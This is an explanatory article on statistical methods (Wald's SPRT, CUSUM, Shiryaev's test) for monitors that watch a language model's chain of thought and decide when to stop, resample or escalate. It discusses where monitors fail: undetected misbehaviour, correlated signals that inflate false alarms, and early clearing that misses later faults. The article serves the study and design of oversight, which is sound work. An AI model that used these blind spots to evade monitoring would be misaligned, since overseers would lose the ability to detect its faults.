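# Sequential hypothesis testing for stopping, resampling or escalating a model's reasoning while it is being generated

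## The decision a monitor faces while a model is still reasoning

Sequential hypothesis testing is a family of statistical methods in which the analyst assesses the evidence after each observation and stops once it is strong enough, without fixing the sample size beforehand. Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University developed the theory during the Second World War to make industrial quality control cheaper. Since 2025, researchers have been applying it to language models that reason at length before they answer. A monitor, a program that runs alongside the model, reads some signal at every step and must decide whether to intervene before the model produces its final answer.

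A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. The chain is often thousands of tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To write each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. Everything it writes in one attempt at one task is a *trace*. A trace is *failing* if it contains the fault the monitor is meant to detect, such as a wrong final answer, a harmful passage or an endless loop, and *healthy* otherwise. Because the text grows one token at a time, an operator can halt it between any two tokens, though few monitors need to check that often. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) allows checks after each token, reasoning step or whole reply in a conversation. A common choice is to divide the chain of thought at blank lines, as Lee,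 Han and Kim do in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026).

### What the monitor can read

The most obvious signal is the text itself, which a keyword rule or a second language model can check as it appears. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which presents a suite of tests for such monitors, reports that they do better when they see the chain of thought than when they see only the model's actions. The text is not a full record, though. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that the chain of thought and the final response differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories and institutes, recommends reading the chain of thought but concedes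 that some misbehaviour will go undetected.

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them. A monitor can use the probability of the token just drawn, or the *entropy* of the whole distribution, which is zero when all the probability is on one token and increases as it spreads over more tokens. Low probability or high entropy suggests uncertainty, which is only weakly related to error.

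A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the long vectors of numbers the model computes for each token. A linear probe computes sₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b), where hₜ is the activation vector at token t, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Single readings can be very noisy. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied their probe to the latest token only, its score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Pooling the activations of all tokens so far, by average or by maximum, gave a steady curve. But successive pooled readings share most of their input, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent readings would.

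A *verifier* is a separate model that scores the trace so far, such as a process reward model, which researchers train to judge the steps of a mathematical solution. Running a verifier at every step adds computation, but it can be worthwhile. Schirmer and colleagues compared a verifier with the lowest token log-probability in each step, using mathematical problems solved by a small Mistral model. With the tolerated false-alarm rate set near 30%, monitors using the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with about half for monitors using log-probabilities.

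The last signal comes from a forced trial answer. The monitor interrupts the trace at a step boundary, appends a phrase such as "Final Answer", lets the model complete a short answer, and then resumes the reasoning from where it stopped. Lee and colleagues allow 24 tokens for each trial and measure the model's confidence in the answer tokens, the entropy of the first answer token, and the length of the current run of identical trial answers. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the entropy over all the answer tokens. Every trial uses tokens, which have to be subtracted from the tokens early stopping saves.

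### What it can do, and what a mistake costs

The default is to let the model run. If the trace is failing, the user waits for all of it and then gets a bad answer. If the model has already found the right answer, continuing only wastes compute, but it can waste a lot. Xu and colleagues found that the redundant reasoning after the answer settles often makes up more than 30% of the trace.

The monitor can also stop the model and take its current answer once that answer appears to have settled. A false alarm then means stopping while the model is still exploring. Xu and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a sample of 100 tasks. Its trial answers were right less than 20% of the time before the entropy dropped and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Stopping a few steps too early can therefore make a correct answer much less likely, while a short delay only wastes a few steps.

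Aborting ends the trace with no answer, which makes sense if the problem is beyond the model, but a false alarm loses an answer that would have been correct. Resampling gives a wrongly flagged trace another chance, because the model starts again or goes back part of the way and continues differently. A monitor that resamples can therefore tolerate more false alarms. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, monitored agents repairing real software. For aborting alone, they aimed to stop no more than about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. For restarting, they found the 5% limit too strict, because it stopped too few runs to make recovery worthwhile. With a 25% limit, restarts that could reuse the interrupted run's code edits raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarts from nothing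 raised it only to 66.8%.

*Escalation* passes the flagged trace to a slower and more accurate check, such as a larger model or a person. A false alarm wastes the checker's time, but the healthy answer is kept if the checker judges it correctly. For a single trace, this is the least harmful kind of false alarm. However, reviewers have limited time, and a monitor that sends them mostly healthy traces will use it up.

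Even when an alarm is correct, the monitor still has to choose an action. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) generated many fresh continuations from successive points along traces that had ended in wrong answers. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. Some traces stayed recoverable to the end, so another attempt might well have worked. Others were recoverable until one particular step and practically unrecoverable after it. Resampling doesn't help when the problem is too hard for the model, and a trace ruined by one step has to be resumed from before that step. On the hard mathematics they used, with two sizes of Qwen3 model, fewer than half of the wrong traces had been recoverable at the outset, which puts a fairly low limit on how many of them resampling the same model could have rescued.

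The type of fault also matters. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) parsed reasoning traces from logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks into trees of intermediate results. Deriving a result again used few tokens and was not associated with more wrong answers. When a model dropped a subgoal that was still achievable, it then spent a median of 47% of the trace elsewhere, with little change in correctness. Traces containing a step that the earlier results did not permit had nearly three times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. An alarm on repetition would therefore have done little to save tokens or prevent wrong answers.

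### Errors, onset and delay

A monitor's rule for when to act has to be a *stopping time*, meaning that the decision at step t may use only what the monitor has observed up to step t. An example is "stop when the entropy has been low for five steps." The rule "stop just before the first wrong step" is not a stopping time, because applying it requires knowing that the next step will be wrong before it has been generated.

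The *false-alarm rate*, alpha, is the probability that the monitor flags a healthy trace at any point before it ends. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. Alpha is hard to control mainly because a flag at any point counts. The *missed-detection rate*, beta, is the probability that the monitor never flags a failing trace, and *power* is one minus beta. A monitor that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero but also has no power, so both rates are needed to evaluate a monitor.

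The *onset* of a failure is the first token or step at which it is present, and the *detection delay* is the number of tokens or steps from onset to alarm. Papers measure timing differently. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, counts tokens from the first one that human annotators marked as hallucinated. Schirmer and colleagues report the fraction of the trace the model had produced when a correct alarm came, so a late alarm may mean that the monitor was slow or that the failure began late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, subtract the onset from the first alarm's position, so the result is negative when the alarm comes before the onset.

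### Will it fail, has it failed, is it about to fail

De Negri and colleagues separate three questions that a single accuracy figure tends to conflate: whether a trace will end in failure, whether the failure has already begun, and whether it is about to begin. They study repetitive looping, in which a model repeats itself until it hits the length limit. A rule that flags any response reaching the limit classifies these traces almost perfectly, but it flags them only at the last token, when it is too late to intervene.

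A monitor may be able to predict that a trace will fail before any fault has occurred. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe that reads only the first step and reaches an AUROC of 0.787, about 98% of its AUROC on the full trace. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing trace scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and 0.5 is chance.) Such an early signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is for the model. It could justify sending the problem to a stronger model, but it doesn't show where to roll back to.

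Telling whether a trace has already gone wrong is harder than predicting that it will end wrong. Subhnil and colleagues could predict from activations that a trace would end wrong, with an AUROC of 0.81, but none of their individual probes located the step that made the trace fail more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length.

Early warning requires a sign that precedes the fault. Li and colleagues looked for one by comparing steps where a failure occurred with similar steps where it could have occurred but did not. On the arithmetic game, the state of the reasoning beforehand separated the two sets with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.91, depending on the type of failure. The separation was weaker on the other two tasks. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) finds that models represent a coming behaviour separately from behaviour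 already in the text, which is some evidence that detecting a fault and forecasting one draw on different information inside the model. If this holds generally, lowering a good detector's threshold will not make it able to forecast faults.

### Why checking repeatedly breaks an ordinary test

The error rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single look at the data. Suppose a check wrongly flags a healthy step 1% of the time, and the monitor applies it at 120 steps. If the steps were independent, a healthy trace would pass every check with probability 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30, so the monitor would wrongly flag about 70% of healthy traces. At 1,000 steps, it would flag nearly all of them.

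The obvious fix is to make each check stricter. Itkin, whose dataset has generations of about 120 tokens, notes that holding the whole generation to a 1% false-alarm rate requires a rate near 1 in 10,000 at each token. Only extreme readings then trigger an alarm, so the test loses power. Setting the per-token rate also requires knowing the number of checks in advance, but the length of a reasoning trace isn't fixed. Some methods instead control the *average run length*, the mean number of healthy tokens between false alarms. An average run length of 100 corresponds to a 1% rate per token, which is a far weaker guarantee than 1% per trace.

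Real steps are not independent. Neighbouring steps share most of their context, so false flags tend to cluster, which usually lowers the share of healthy traces flagged. If flags came in solid blocks of ten steps, the 120 checks would amount to 12 independent ones, and the monitor would flag about 11% of healthy traces. If all 120 checks always agreed, it would flag 1%. The average number of false flags per healthy trace is 1.2 in every case, so the share of healthy traces flagged cannot be calculated from the per-step rate alone and has to be measured on whole traces. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026) measures it on one benchmark and reports alarms on 3 of 62 healthy traces, or 4.84%. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of 1% or of 13%.

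Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, distinguishes confidence, a number computed from the model's output, from validity, which is whether a procedure achieves its stated error rate under the conditions of use. A sharper confidence signal does not by itself fix the problem shown by the arithmetic above.

### The likelihood ratio

Testing each step separately also discards the evidence from earlier steps. A monitor can instead accumulate evidence across steps. The natural measure of the evidence from each observation is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is in a failing trace than in a healthy one.

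Suppose the monitor records only whether a step contains an unusually uncertain token, and that this happens in 20% of the steps of failing traces and 10% of the steps of healthy ones. An uncertain step has a likelihood ratio of 2. A step without an uncertain token has a ratio of 80/90, about 0.89, which is mild evidence that the trace is healthy. After three uncertain steps and two ordinary ones, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 6.3. If one trace in ten fails, the odds of failure were 1 to 9 at the start and are now 6.3 to 9, a probability of about 41%.

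Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running sum, which drifts upward in failing traces and downward in healthy ones. The average step in a failing trace is the *divergence* D, here about 0.044 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At that rate, the combined ratio takes roughly a hundred steps to reach 100, so a signal this weak can support a strong conclusion only if the trace is long enough.

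Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the steps are independent within each kind of trace. Otherwise each ratio must be conditioned on the earlier scores, and Sadhuka and colleagues point out that verifier scores generally do depend on one another. The true probabilities are also unknown, so they train a classifier to estimate the probability of failure from the scores so far. Dividing the classifier's odds of failure by the initial odds estimates the accumulated ratio. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares this ratio with two limits, and CUSUM, a related method, adapts the sum to a fault that begins partway through.

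Evidence on how well these methods work comes from theory, controlled experiments and systems in use. Theory can establish what error rate or delay follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a real model's signals satisfy them. Controlled experiments on traces with known outcomes can measure false alarms, power and delay for a particular model, task and signal. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors. Observing those systems can show what operators run in practice and what burden their alarms create, but rarely how many failures the monitors miss.

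## Wald's sequential probability ratio test and its error guarantees

A monitor based on a running likelihood ratio needs thresholds at which to act. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the classical method for setting them, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which uses one threshold for declaring a trace failing and another for declaring it healthy. The designer calculates both thresholds from the error rates they are willing to accept.

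### The two thresholds

Let f₁(x) be the probability of reading x at a step of a failing trace, and f₀(x) the probability of the same reading in a healthy one. The monitor starts at zero and adds the log-likelihood ratio of each reading as it arrives:

Sₜ = log[f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] + … + log[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]

The monitor compares the sum Sₜ with log A and log B, where A is greater than one and B is between zero and one. If Sₜ reaches log A, the monitor flags the trace as failing. If Sₜ falls to log B, it marks the trace as healthy and stops monitoring. If Sₜ is between the two thresholds, it reads another step.

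The values of A and B come from a short argument. Take any sequence of readings that ends in an alarm. The likelihood ratio at that point is at least A, so the sequence is at least A times as probable in a failing trace as in a healthy one. Adding up all such sequences gives

1 − beta ≥ A × alpha,

where alpha and beta are the error rates the test really has. The same argument at the lower threshold gives beta ≤ B × (1 − alpha). If the ratio always stopped exactly on a threshold, both inequalities would be equalities, and solving them gives Wald's thresholds:

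A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha).

The two inequalities are exact, but the thresholds are approximate because the last reading usually carries the ratio past the threshold, which statisticians call *overshoot*. As an exception, MIT's lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) construct signals in which each reading multiplies the ratio by either t or 1/t. If A and B are whole powers of t, the ratio cannot jump past them and the formulas are exact.

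With Wald's thresholds, the true false-alarm rate can be as high as alpha/(1 − beta) and the true missed-detection rate as high as beta/(1 − alpha). Their sum can't exceed alpha + beta, so at most one of them can be over its target. For alpha = 0.01 and beta = 0.05, the false-alarm rate could reach 1.05%, a negligible increase over the 1% target. If the designer accepts missing half of the failures (beta = 0.5), it could reach 2%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that setting A = 1/alpha and B = beta keeps both error rates within their targets but makes the test somewhat longer.

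Overshoot more often makes the test conservative. The evidence exceeds the threshold when the alarm is raised, so errors are rarer than planned and the test runs longer than necessary. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, expects the effect to be moderate because the excess comes from a single observation and cannot accumulate. Fischer and Ramdas avoid some of the extra observations by increasing each step's ratio as much as the false-alarm guarantee allows. On simulated normal data, for a test with only the upper threshold, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations, with larger savings when each observation was more informative.

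### How many steps a decision takes

*Wald's identity* gives the expected length of the test. If the steps are independent and identically distributed and the expected number of steps is finite, the expected sum when the test stops equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the expected value of a step. This holds even though the stopping time depends on the data, because the decision to take another step depends only on the steps before it.

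Ignoring overshoot, the sum stops at log A or log B. On a failing trace it stops at log A with probability 1 − beta, and its average step is the divergence D, so

expected steps on a failing trace ≈ [(1 − beta) log A + beta log B] / D.

For a healthy trace, the weights become alpha for log A and 1 − alpha for log B, and the divisor is the average step on healthy data, which is negative. The length therefore grows only logarithmically as the error targets tighten. Cutting alpha from 1% to 0.1% adds about 2.3 nats to the upper threshold, while halving D doubles the length, so improving the signal usually shortens the test more than loosening the error targets does.

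### A worked example

Suppose a probe fires on 5% of steps in healthy traces and 20% of steps in failing ones, and the designer wants alpha = 0.01 and beta = 0.05. Then A = 0.95/0.01 = 95 and B = 0.05/0.99, about 0.051. On the log scale, the thresholds are 4.554 and −2.986. Each firing has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and adds 1.386 to the cumulative log-likelihood ratio, while each silent step has a ratio of 0.80/0.95 and subtracts 0.172.

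Here is a trace on which the probe fires at steps 3, 5, 8 and 9:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | silent | silent | fires | silent | fires | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| Sum | −0.17 | −0.34 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 3.30 | 4.69 |

The sum passes 4.554 at step 9 and the monitor flags the trace. The ratio is then about 108, above the threshold of 95. One more silent step before the last firing would have left the sum at 4.51, and the monitor would have continued. An alarm requires at least four firings. A trace that opens with 18 silent steps is cleared at the eighteenth, which happens to 40% of healthy traces and 1.8% of failing ones.

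On average, the log-likelihood ratio rises by 0.140 per step on a failing trace and falls by 0.094 on a healthy one, so the formulas predict a decision after about 30 steps on a failing trace and 31 on a healthy one. A fixed-length test that counts firings needs about 60 steps by the normal approximation, or 69 by an exact binomial calculation.

This example is simple enough to solve exactly by tracking the probability of every firing count from step to step. The true false-alarm rate is about 0.6% and the missed-detection rate about 4.6%. The average length is about 34 steps on failing traces and 32 on healthy ones, still roughly half of the fixed test's 69 steps. Lehmann reports the same pattern for a similar problem that tests a rate of 5% against one of 17%, with error targets of 5% and 10%. The false-alarm rate was 3.1%, and the average length under the higher rate was 30 observations,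 against a predicted 25. In both cases most of the discrepancy is at the upper threshold, because a firing moves the sum much further than a silent step does.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test has a shorter expected length under either hypothesis. A test with the same error rates therefore cannot decide sooner, on average, on failing traces by taking longer on healthy ones.

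The proof that the test is optimal relies on strict conditions: the observations are independent, they share one distribution, and the analyst knows in advance that it is one of two completely specified distributions. *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Skibinsky, 1963) states these conditions in full and fills some gaps in the original proof.

Lehmann's version of the proof helps show where reasoning traces depart from these conditions. It assigns a loss to each kind of error and to each observation, and gives the two hypotheses starting probabilities. After any number of observations, the analyst can't undo the losses already incurred and still has an unlimited supply of new observations. The analyst therefore faces the same problem as at the start, except that the probability of failure has changed. The best policy must be to continue while that probability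 stays between two fixed limits. Because the probability rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, those limits correspond to fixed thresholds A and B on the ratio. If the steps are dependent, or if the trace is about to end, the remaining problem is different from the original one, and fixed thresholds need not be best.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem concerns the error rates the test attains, which may differ from the designer's targets. In Lehmann's example, thresholds found by trial and error kept both error rates within their targets and cut the average number of observations under the hypothesis with the higher rate from 30.0 to 26.1.

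### Dependent steps

Signals from a language model are far from independent. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, recorded a small DeepSeek model's confidence at every token of 8,000 chains of thought on mathematical problems. Most of the variation came from slow drifts, so values stayed correlated over long stretches. At words such as "Wait", confidence dropped by about one standard deviation and took around 50 tokens to recover, and this pattern had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains. A monitor that treated each token as independent evidence would count a single drop dozens of times.

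Much weaker dependence can also push the false-alarm rate above its target. Suppose the probe in the example produced a new reading only every second step and repeated it in between. The monitor would count every firing twice, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.6% to about 5%, five times the target. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, an online textbook chapter, warns that treating correlated data as independent can produce error rates orders of magnitude above target.

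If the monitor conditions each ratio on the earlier readings, the two error inequalities still hold, since their derivation only compares the probabilities of whole sequences. However, the SPRT is no longer exactly optimal. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes Tze Leung Lai's 1981 proof that, for dependent data, the SPRT is still close to the shortest possible test as both error rates shrink towards zero, provided that the average evidence per step settles quickly enough to a fixed value under each hypothesis.

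Reasoning traces may well not meet that condition. If a probe fires more often on hard problems than on easy ones, each trace's average settles at its own value rather than at one shared by all failing traces. The result also applies to very long tests with very small error rates, whereas a trace may have only a hundred steps. The result gives some reason to expect the SPRT to do reasonably well on dependent signals, but it doesn't quantify how well.

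### Unknown distributions

In practice the designer has to estimate f₁ and f₀. In the example, the 5% and 20% would be averages over past labelled traces, and the probe may fire on fewer than 20% of the steps in an individual failing trace. If it fires on 11% of them, the sum barely drifts in either direction. Wald's approximations then give a 40% chance of an alarm, instead of the 95% the designer asked for, and an average of about 57 steps to reach a decision, nearly twice the planned length.

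The SPRT can lose its advantage over a fixed-length test in intermediate cases like this. In Lehmann's example, with hypothesised rates of 40% and 60% and error targets of 0.5%, a fixed-length test needs 160 observations, while the SPRT averages 170 if the true rate is 50%. In a simulation with normally distributed data, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports averages of about 24 observations when either hypothesis was true and 42 when the truth lay midway between them. One run in the middle case took 384 observations.

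Estimating the distributions from data creates a further gap between theory and practice. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), which adapts Wald's test to online experiments, notes that its scores are true log-likelihood ratios only if the variances are known and the target effect is fixed, but the method estimates the variances and updates the target effect as data arrive. For language models, Sadhuka and colleagues applied a randomised version of the 1/alpha threshold to an estimated ratio. This kept false alarms within the target rate on one dataset but not on two others, probably because of errors in the estimate. Guarantees that hold with learned ratios need a different construction, or thresholds set on a calibration set.

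### Traces that end before a decision

The SPRT has no maximum length, but every trace ends when the model finishes or hits a token limit. In the example, 9% of healthy traces and 12% of failing ones would still be undecided after 60 steps. A designer has to decide in advance what the monitor does with these traces.

Stopping the test at a fixed limit is known as *truncation*. Wald's version, which *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) applies to cosmic-ray data, forces a decision at the last step by flagging the trace if the ratio is above one, meaning that the sum is positive. This adds false alarms: some healthy traces end with a slightly positive sum that would have fallen to the lower threshold if the trace had gone on. The alternative is to raise no alarm on undecided traces, which adds misses instead. Exact calculation for the example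 gives these error rates:

| Limit | Undecided traces | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 60 steps | flag if the sum is positive | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| 60 steps | no alarm | 0.5% | 16% |
| 10 steps | flag if the sum is positive | 8.6% | 38% |
| 10 steps | no alarm | 0.06% | 91% |

According to TU Berlin's chapter, truncation usually has a negligible effect if the limit is at least twice the expected length on failing data. The approximate expected length here is 30, so a limit of 60 meets that rule, but forced decisions still raise the false-alarm rate to more than twice its target. The rule allows too short a limit when alpha is as small as 1%, because even a few forced alarms are large relative to that target. For tight limits, the chapter recommends computing new thresholds numerically. On ten-step traces, no choice of thresholds would help much,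 because the signal is too weak to separate the two kinds of trace in so few readings.

Another option is to report indecision as its own outcome. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses an SPRT to decide when to stop a debate among language models, with a hard limit of typically six or eight rounds. If the test has reached neither threshold by then, the system returns its best available answer and marks it as capped, to distinguish it from a decision that the models disagree. A reasoning monitor could send undecided traces to a stronger check, if there are few enough of them.

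Gary Lorden's *2-SPRT*, from 1976, is designed to avoid very long runs by adding a third hypothesis between the other two. It flags the trace once the data favour the middle hypothesis strongly enough over "healthy", and clears it once they favour the middle strongly enough over "failing". Data that sit in the middle keep Wald's test undecided, but in the 2-SPRT they count against both original hypotheses. In the simulation from *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, a 2-SPRT with a similar error rate could never take more than 79 observations, while the SPRT's longest run took 384. The 2-SPRT's average run was longer than the SPRT's under the two original hypotheses (27 observations against about 24) but shorter midway between them (37 against 42). That looks like a worthwhile trade-off for a trace with a known token limit, though the 2-SPRT relies on the same assumptions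 about the signal as Wald's test.

How a trace ends is often informative, but all these calculations ignore it. In Mallappa's experiment, 17.7% of the chains on competition mathematics reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer, so they counted as wrong. If the monitored fault is a wrong or missing answer, an undecided trace at the token limit is much more likely to be faulty than its sum indicates, so "no alarm" is a poor default.

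### Why clearing early is riskier than flagging early

Wald's test assumes that a trace is either failing from the first step or healthy to the last. Many traces are neither, because the model reasons soundly for a while and then makes a mistake. Evidence for raising an alarm therefore stays relevant longer than evidence for clearing the trace, since a trace that contains a mistake counts as failing whatever follows, but one that has been healthy so far can still go wrong.

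In the example, by step 36 the test has cleared 77% of the traces that have been healthy up to then, and it no longer monitors them. If the failure begins at step 37, the test's power cannot exceed 23%, however obvious the failure is. The guaranteed missed-detection rate of about 5% applies only to traces that were failing from the start.

False alarms and wrong clearances also have different consequences. Escalation or resampling can correct a false alarm, but nobody checks again after a wrong clearance. Clearing early saves only the computation for further monitoring, and a linear probe needs very little.

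The simplest precaution is to remove the lower threshold and set the upper one at 1/alpha. Fischer and Ramdas note that stopping early in favour of the healthy hypothesis never raises the false-alarm rate but can reduce power. Without the lower threshold, the chance that a healthy trace triggers an alarm is still at most alpha, however long the trace is. In the example, the upper threshold rises from 95 to 100, which changes very few alarms.

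Early healthy evidence still delays detection, however, because it stays in the sum. After 100 healthy steps, the sum averages −9.4. If a failure begins then, triggering an alarm takes about 100 steps, instead of 33 from zero. CUSUM avoids this extra delay by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, but it loses the limit on false alarms over a whole trace.

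## Detecting a change partway through a trace: CUSUM and the price of delay

A model may reason soundly for 299 steps and make its first mistake at step 300. *Quickest change detection* is the branch of sequential analysis that deals with such shifts. In its simplest version, the readings are independent and come from a healthy distribution f₀ before the onset of failure and from a failing distribution f₁ from the onset onwards. The designer knows both distributions but not when, or whether, the onset will occur. An alarm before the onset is false, and an alarm after it is correct but late.

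### Page's recursion

The standard method is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Like Wald's test, it adds up log-likelihood ratios, but it never lets the sum fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]), with S₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm as soon as Sₜ reaches a threshold h. It has no lower threshold, so it never clears a trace.

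The reset discards the evidence of earlier sound steps, which stays in Wald's sum and delays detection there.

Take again the probe that fires on 5% of healthy steps and 20% of failing ones. A firing adds 1.386 to the sum and a silent step subtracts 0.172. Let h be log 100, or 4.605, which is also the upper threshold of a one-sided Wald test with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Here is a trace that turns bad at step 31, with both sums as they stand at the end of each row:

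| Steps | Probe | Wald's sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | silent | −3.44 | 0 |
| 21 | fires | −2.05 | 1.39 |
| 22–30 | silent | −3.60 | 0 |
| 31–33 (failure begins) | silent | −4.11 | 0 |
| 34 | fires | −2.73 | 1.39 |
| 35–37 | silent | −3.24 | 0.87 |
| 38 | fires | −1.86 | 2.26 |
| 39–42 | silent | −2.54 | 1.57 |
| 43 | fires | −1.16 | 2.96 |
| 44 | silent | −1.33 | 2.78 |
| 45 | fires | 0.06 | 4.17 |
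| 46–47 | silent | −0.29 | 3.83 |
| 48 | fires | 1.10 | 5.21 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at step 48, 17 steps after the onset, when Wald's sum is only 1.10. The firing at step 21 occurred by chance during healthy reasoning, and nine silent steps brought CUSUM back to zero.

The CUSUM value equals Wald's sum minus the lowest value of that sum so far. At step 48 that is 1.10 − (−4.11) = 5.21. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is equivalent to comparing all possible onsets of the change and using the most likely one. The most likely onset is the step after the CUSUM value was last zero, which here is step 34. A system that resamples could use this as a rough rollback point, though in this trace it would keep three bad steps.

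An older method, the *Shewhart chart*, compares only the latest likelihood ratio with a threshold. With this probe, it could either raise an alarm at every firing or never raise one. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart has the best chance of detecting a change on the step where it occurs, but it needs each reading to be informative on its own.

### How short the delay can be

CUSUM behaves like a series of Wald tests, each with a lower threshold of zero and an upper threshold of h. Every return to zero ends one test and starts the next. If no change has occurred, each test ends in an alarm with probability at most e^(−h). A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h tests on average, and since each test takes at least one step, the average run length (ARL) is at least e^h.

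After the onset, the sum rises by D per step on average, so the alarm takes about h/D steps. Setting h to ln(ARL) gives

delay ≈ ln(ARL)/D.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no rule can do substantially better than CUSUM when false alarms are very rare. The delay grows only logarithmically, as the length of Wald's test does, so multiplying the ARL by ten adds 2.3/D steps.

Lorden's result depends on how one measures delay, because the delay varies with where the onset falls and the readings before it. His criterion averages the delay over the readings after the onset, then takes the worst case over all onsets and earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a sum of zero at the onset, its lowest possible value. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that a designer can therefore measure the worst-case delay by simulating traces that fail from the first step.

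George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion at every ARL, so no rule with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay. Both results assume independent readings, two known distributions and a single change that does not reverse. Moshe Pollak's criterion is less pessimistic because it averages over the earlier readings that did not trigger an alarm. CUSUM is optimal under that criterion only in the limit of rare false alarms.

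The formula ln(ARL)/D also applies only in that limit and can be far off at ordinary settings. For the probe above, an exact calculation at h = 4.605 gives an ARL of about 1,820 steps, instead of 100, and an average delay of about 30 steps. The formula gives a minimum delay of 54 steps for that ARL, much longer than CUSUM's actual delay. The gap arises because only 15% of the small Wald tests reach h on a failing trace, and the rest return to zero. Wald's inequality then limits each test's false-alarm chance to 0.15% instead of 1%. The tests also last more than one step on average, and overshoot makes false alarms even rarer.

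The same caution applies to Itkin's calculated minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for detecting hallucinations. That figure comes from putting an ARL of 100 and an estimated D of 3.5 nats into the formula, so it is a rough guide to scale rather than a strict limit.

### Shiryaev's version: the probability that a change has happened

Albert Shiryaev's approach, from the early 1960s, adds an assumption about the onset. If the trace has not failed yet, it starts to fail at the next step with a fixed probability p. The monitor can then calculate the probability that the onset has already happened, given the readings so far. In terms of odds, the update is

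new odds = (old odds + p)/(1 − p) × f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ).

The monitor raises an alarm when the probability that the onset has occurred crosses a threshold. A threshold of 1 − α limits the probability of an alarm before the onset to α, because whenever an alarm sounds, the probability that the trace is still healthy is at most α. Shiryaev proved that if the threshold makes the false-alarm probability exactly α, no other rule with a false-alarm probability of at most α has a shorter average delay. The proof resembles Lehmann's for Wald's test and assumes that the chance of an onset is the same at every step.

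With p = 1%, the trace in the table has a 5% probability of failure after 20 silent steps. The probability rises to 52% at step 38, 90% at step 45 and 96% at step 48, so a 95% threshold triggers an alarm at the same step as CUSUM. Because each step brings a new chance of failure, the probability stays near 5% however many silent steps pass. This has much the same effect as CUSUM's reset.

Knowing p helps most when the signal is weak. The approximate delay is |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − p)|). An onset probability of 0.4% adds 0.004 to the denominator, which is negligible if D is 0.5 but substantial if D is 0.01. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared the theory with simulation for normally distributed readings whose mean rises by one standard deviation, with p = 1%. At a false-alarm probability of 0.056%, the simulated delay averaged 18.6 readings. The simple formula gives 14.7, and their refined calculation,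 which assumes that the change comes at the start, gives 21.1.

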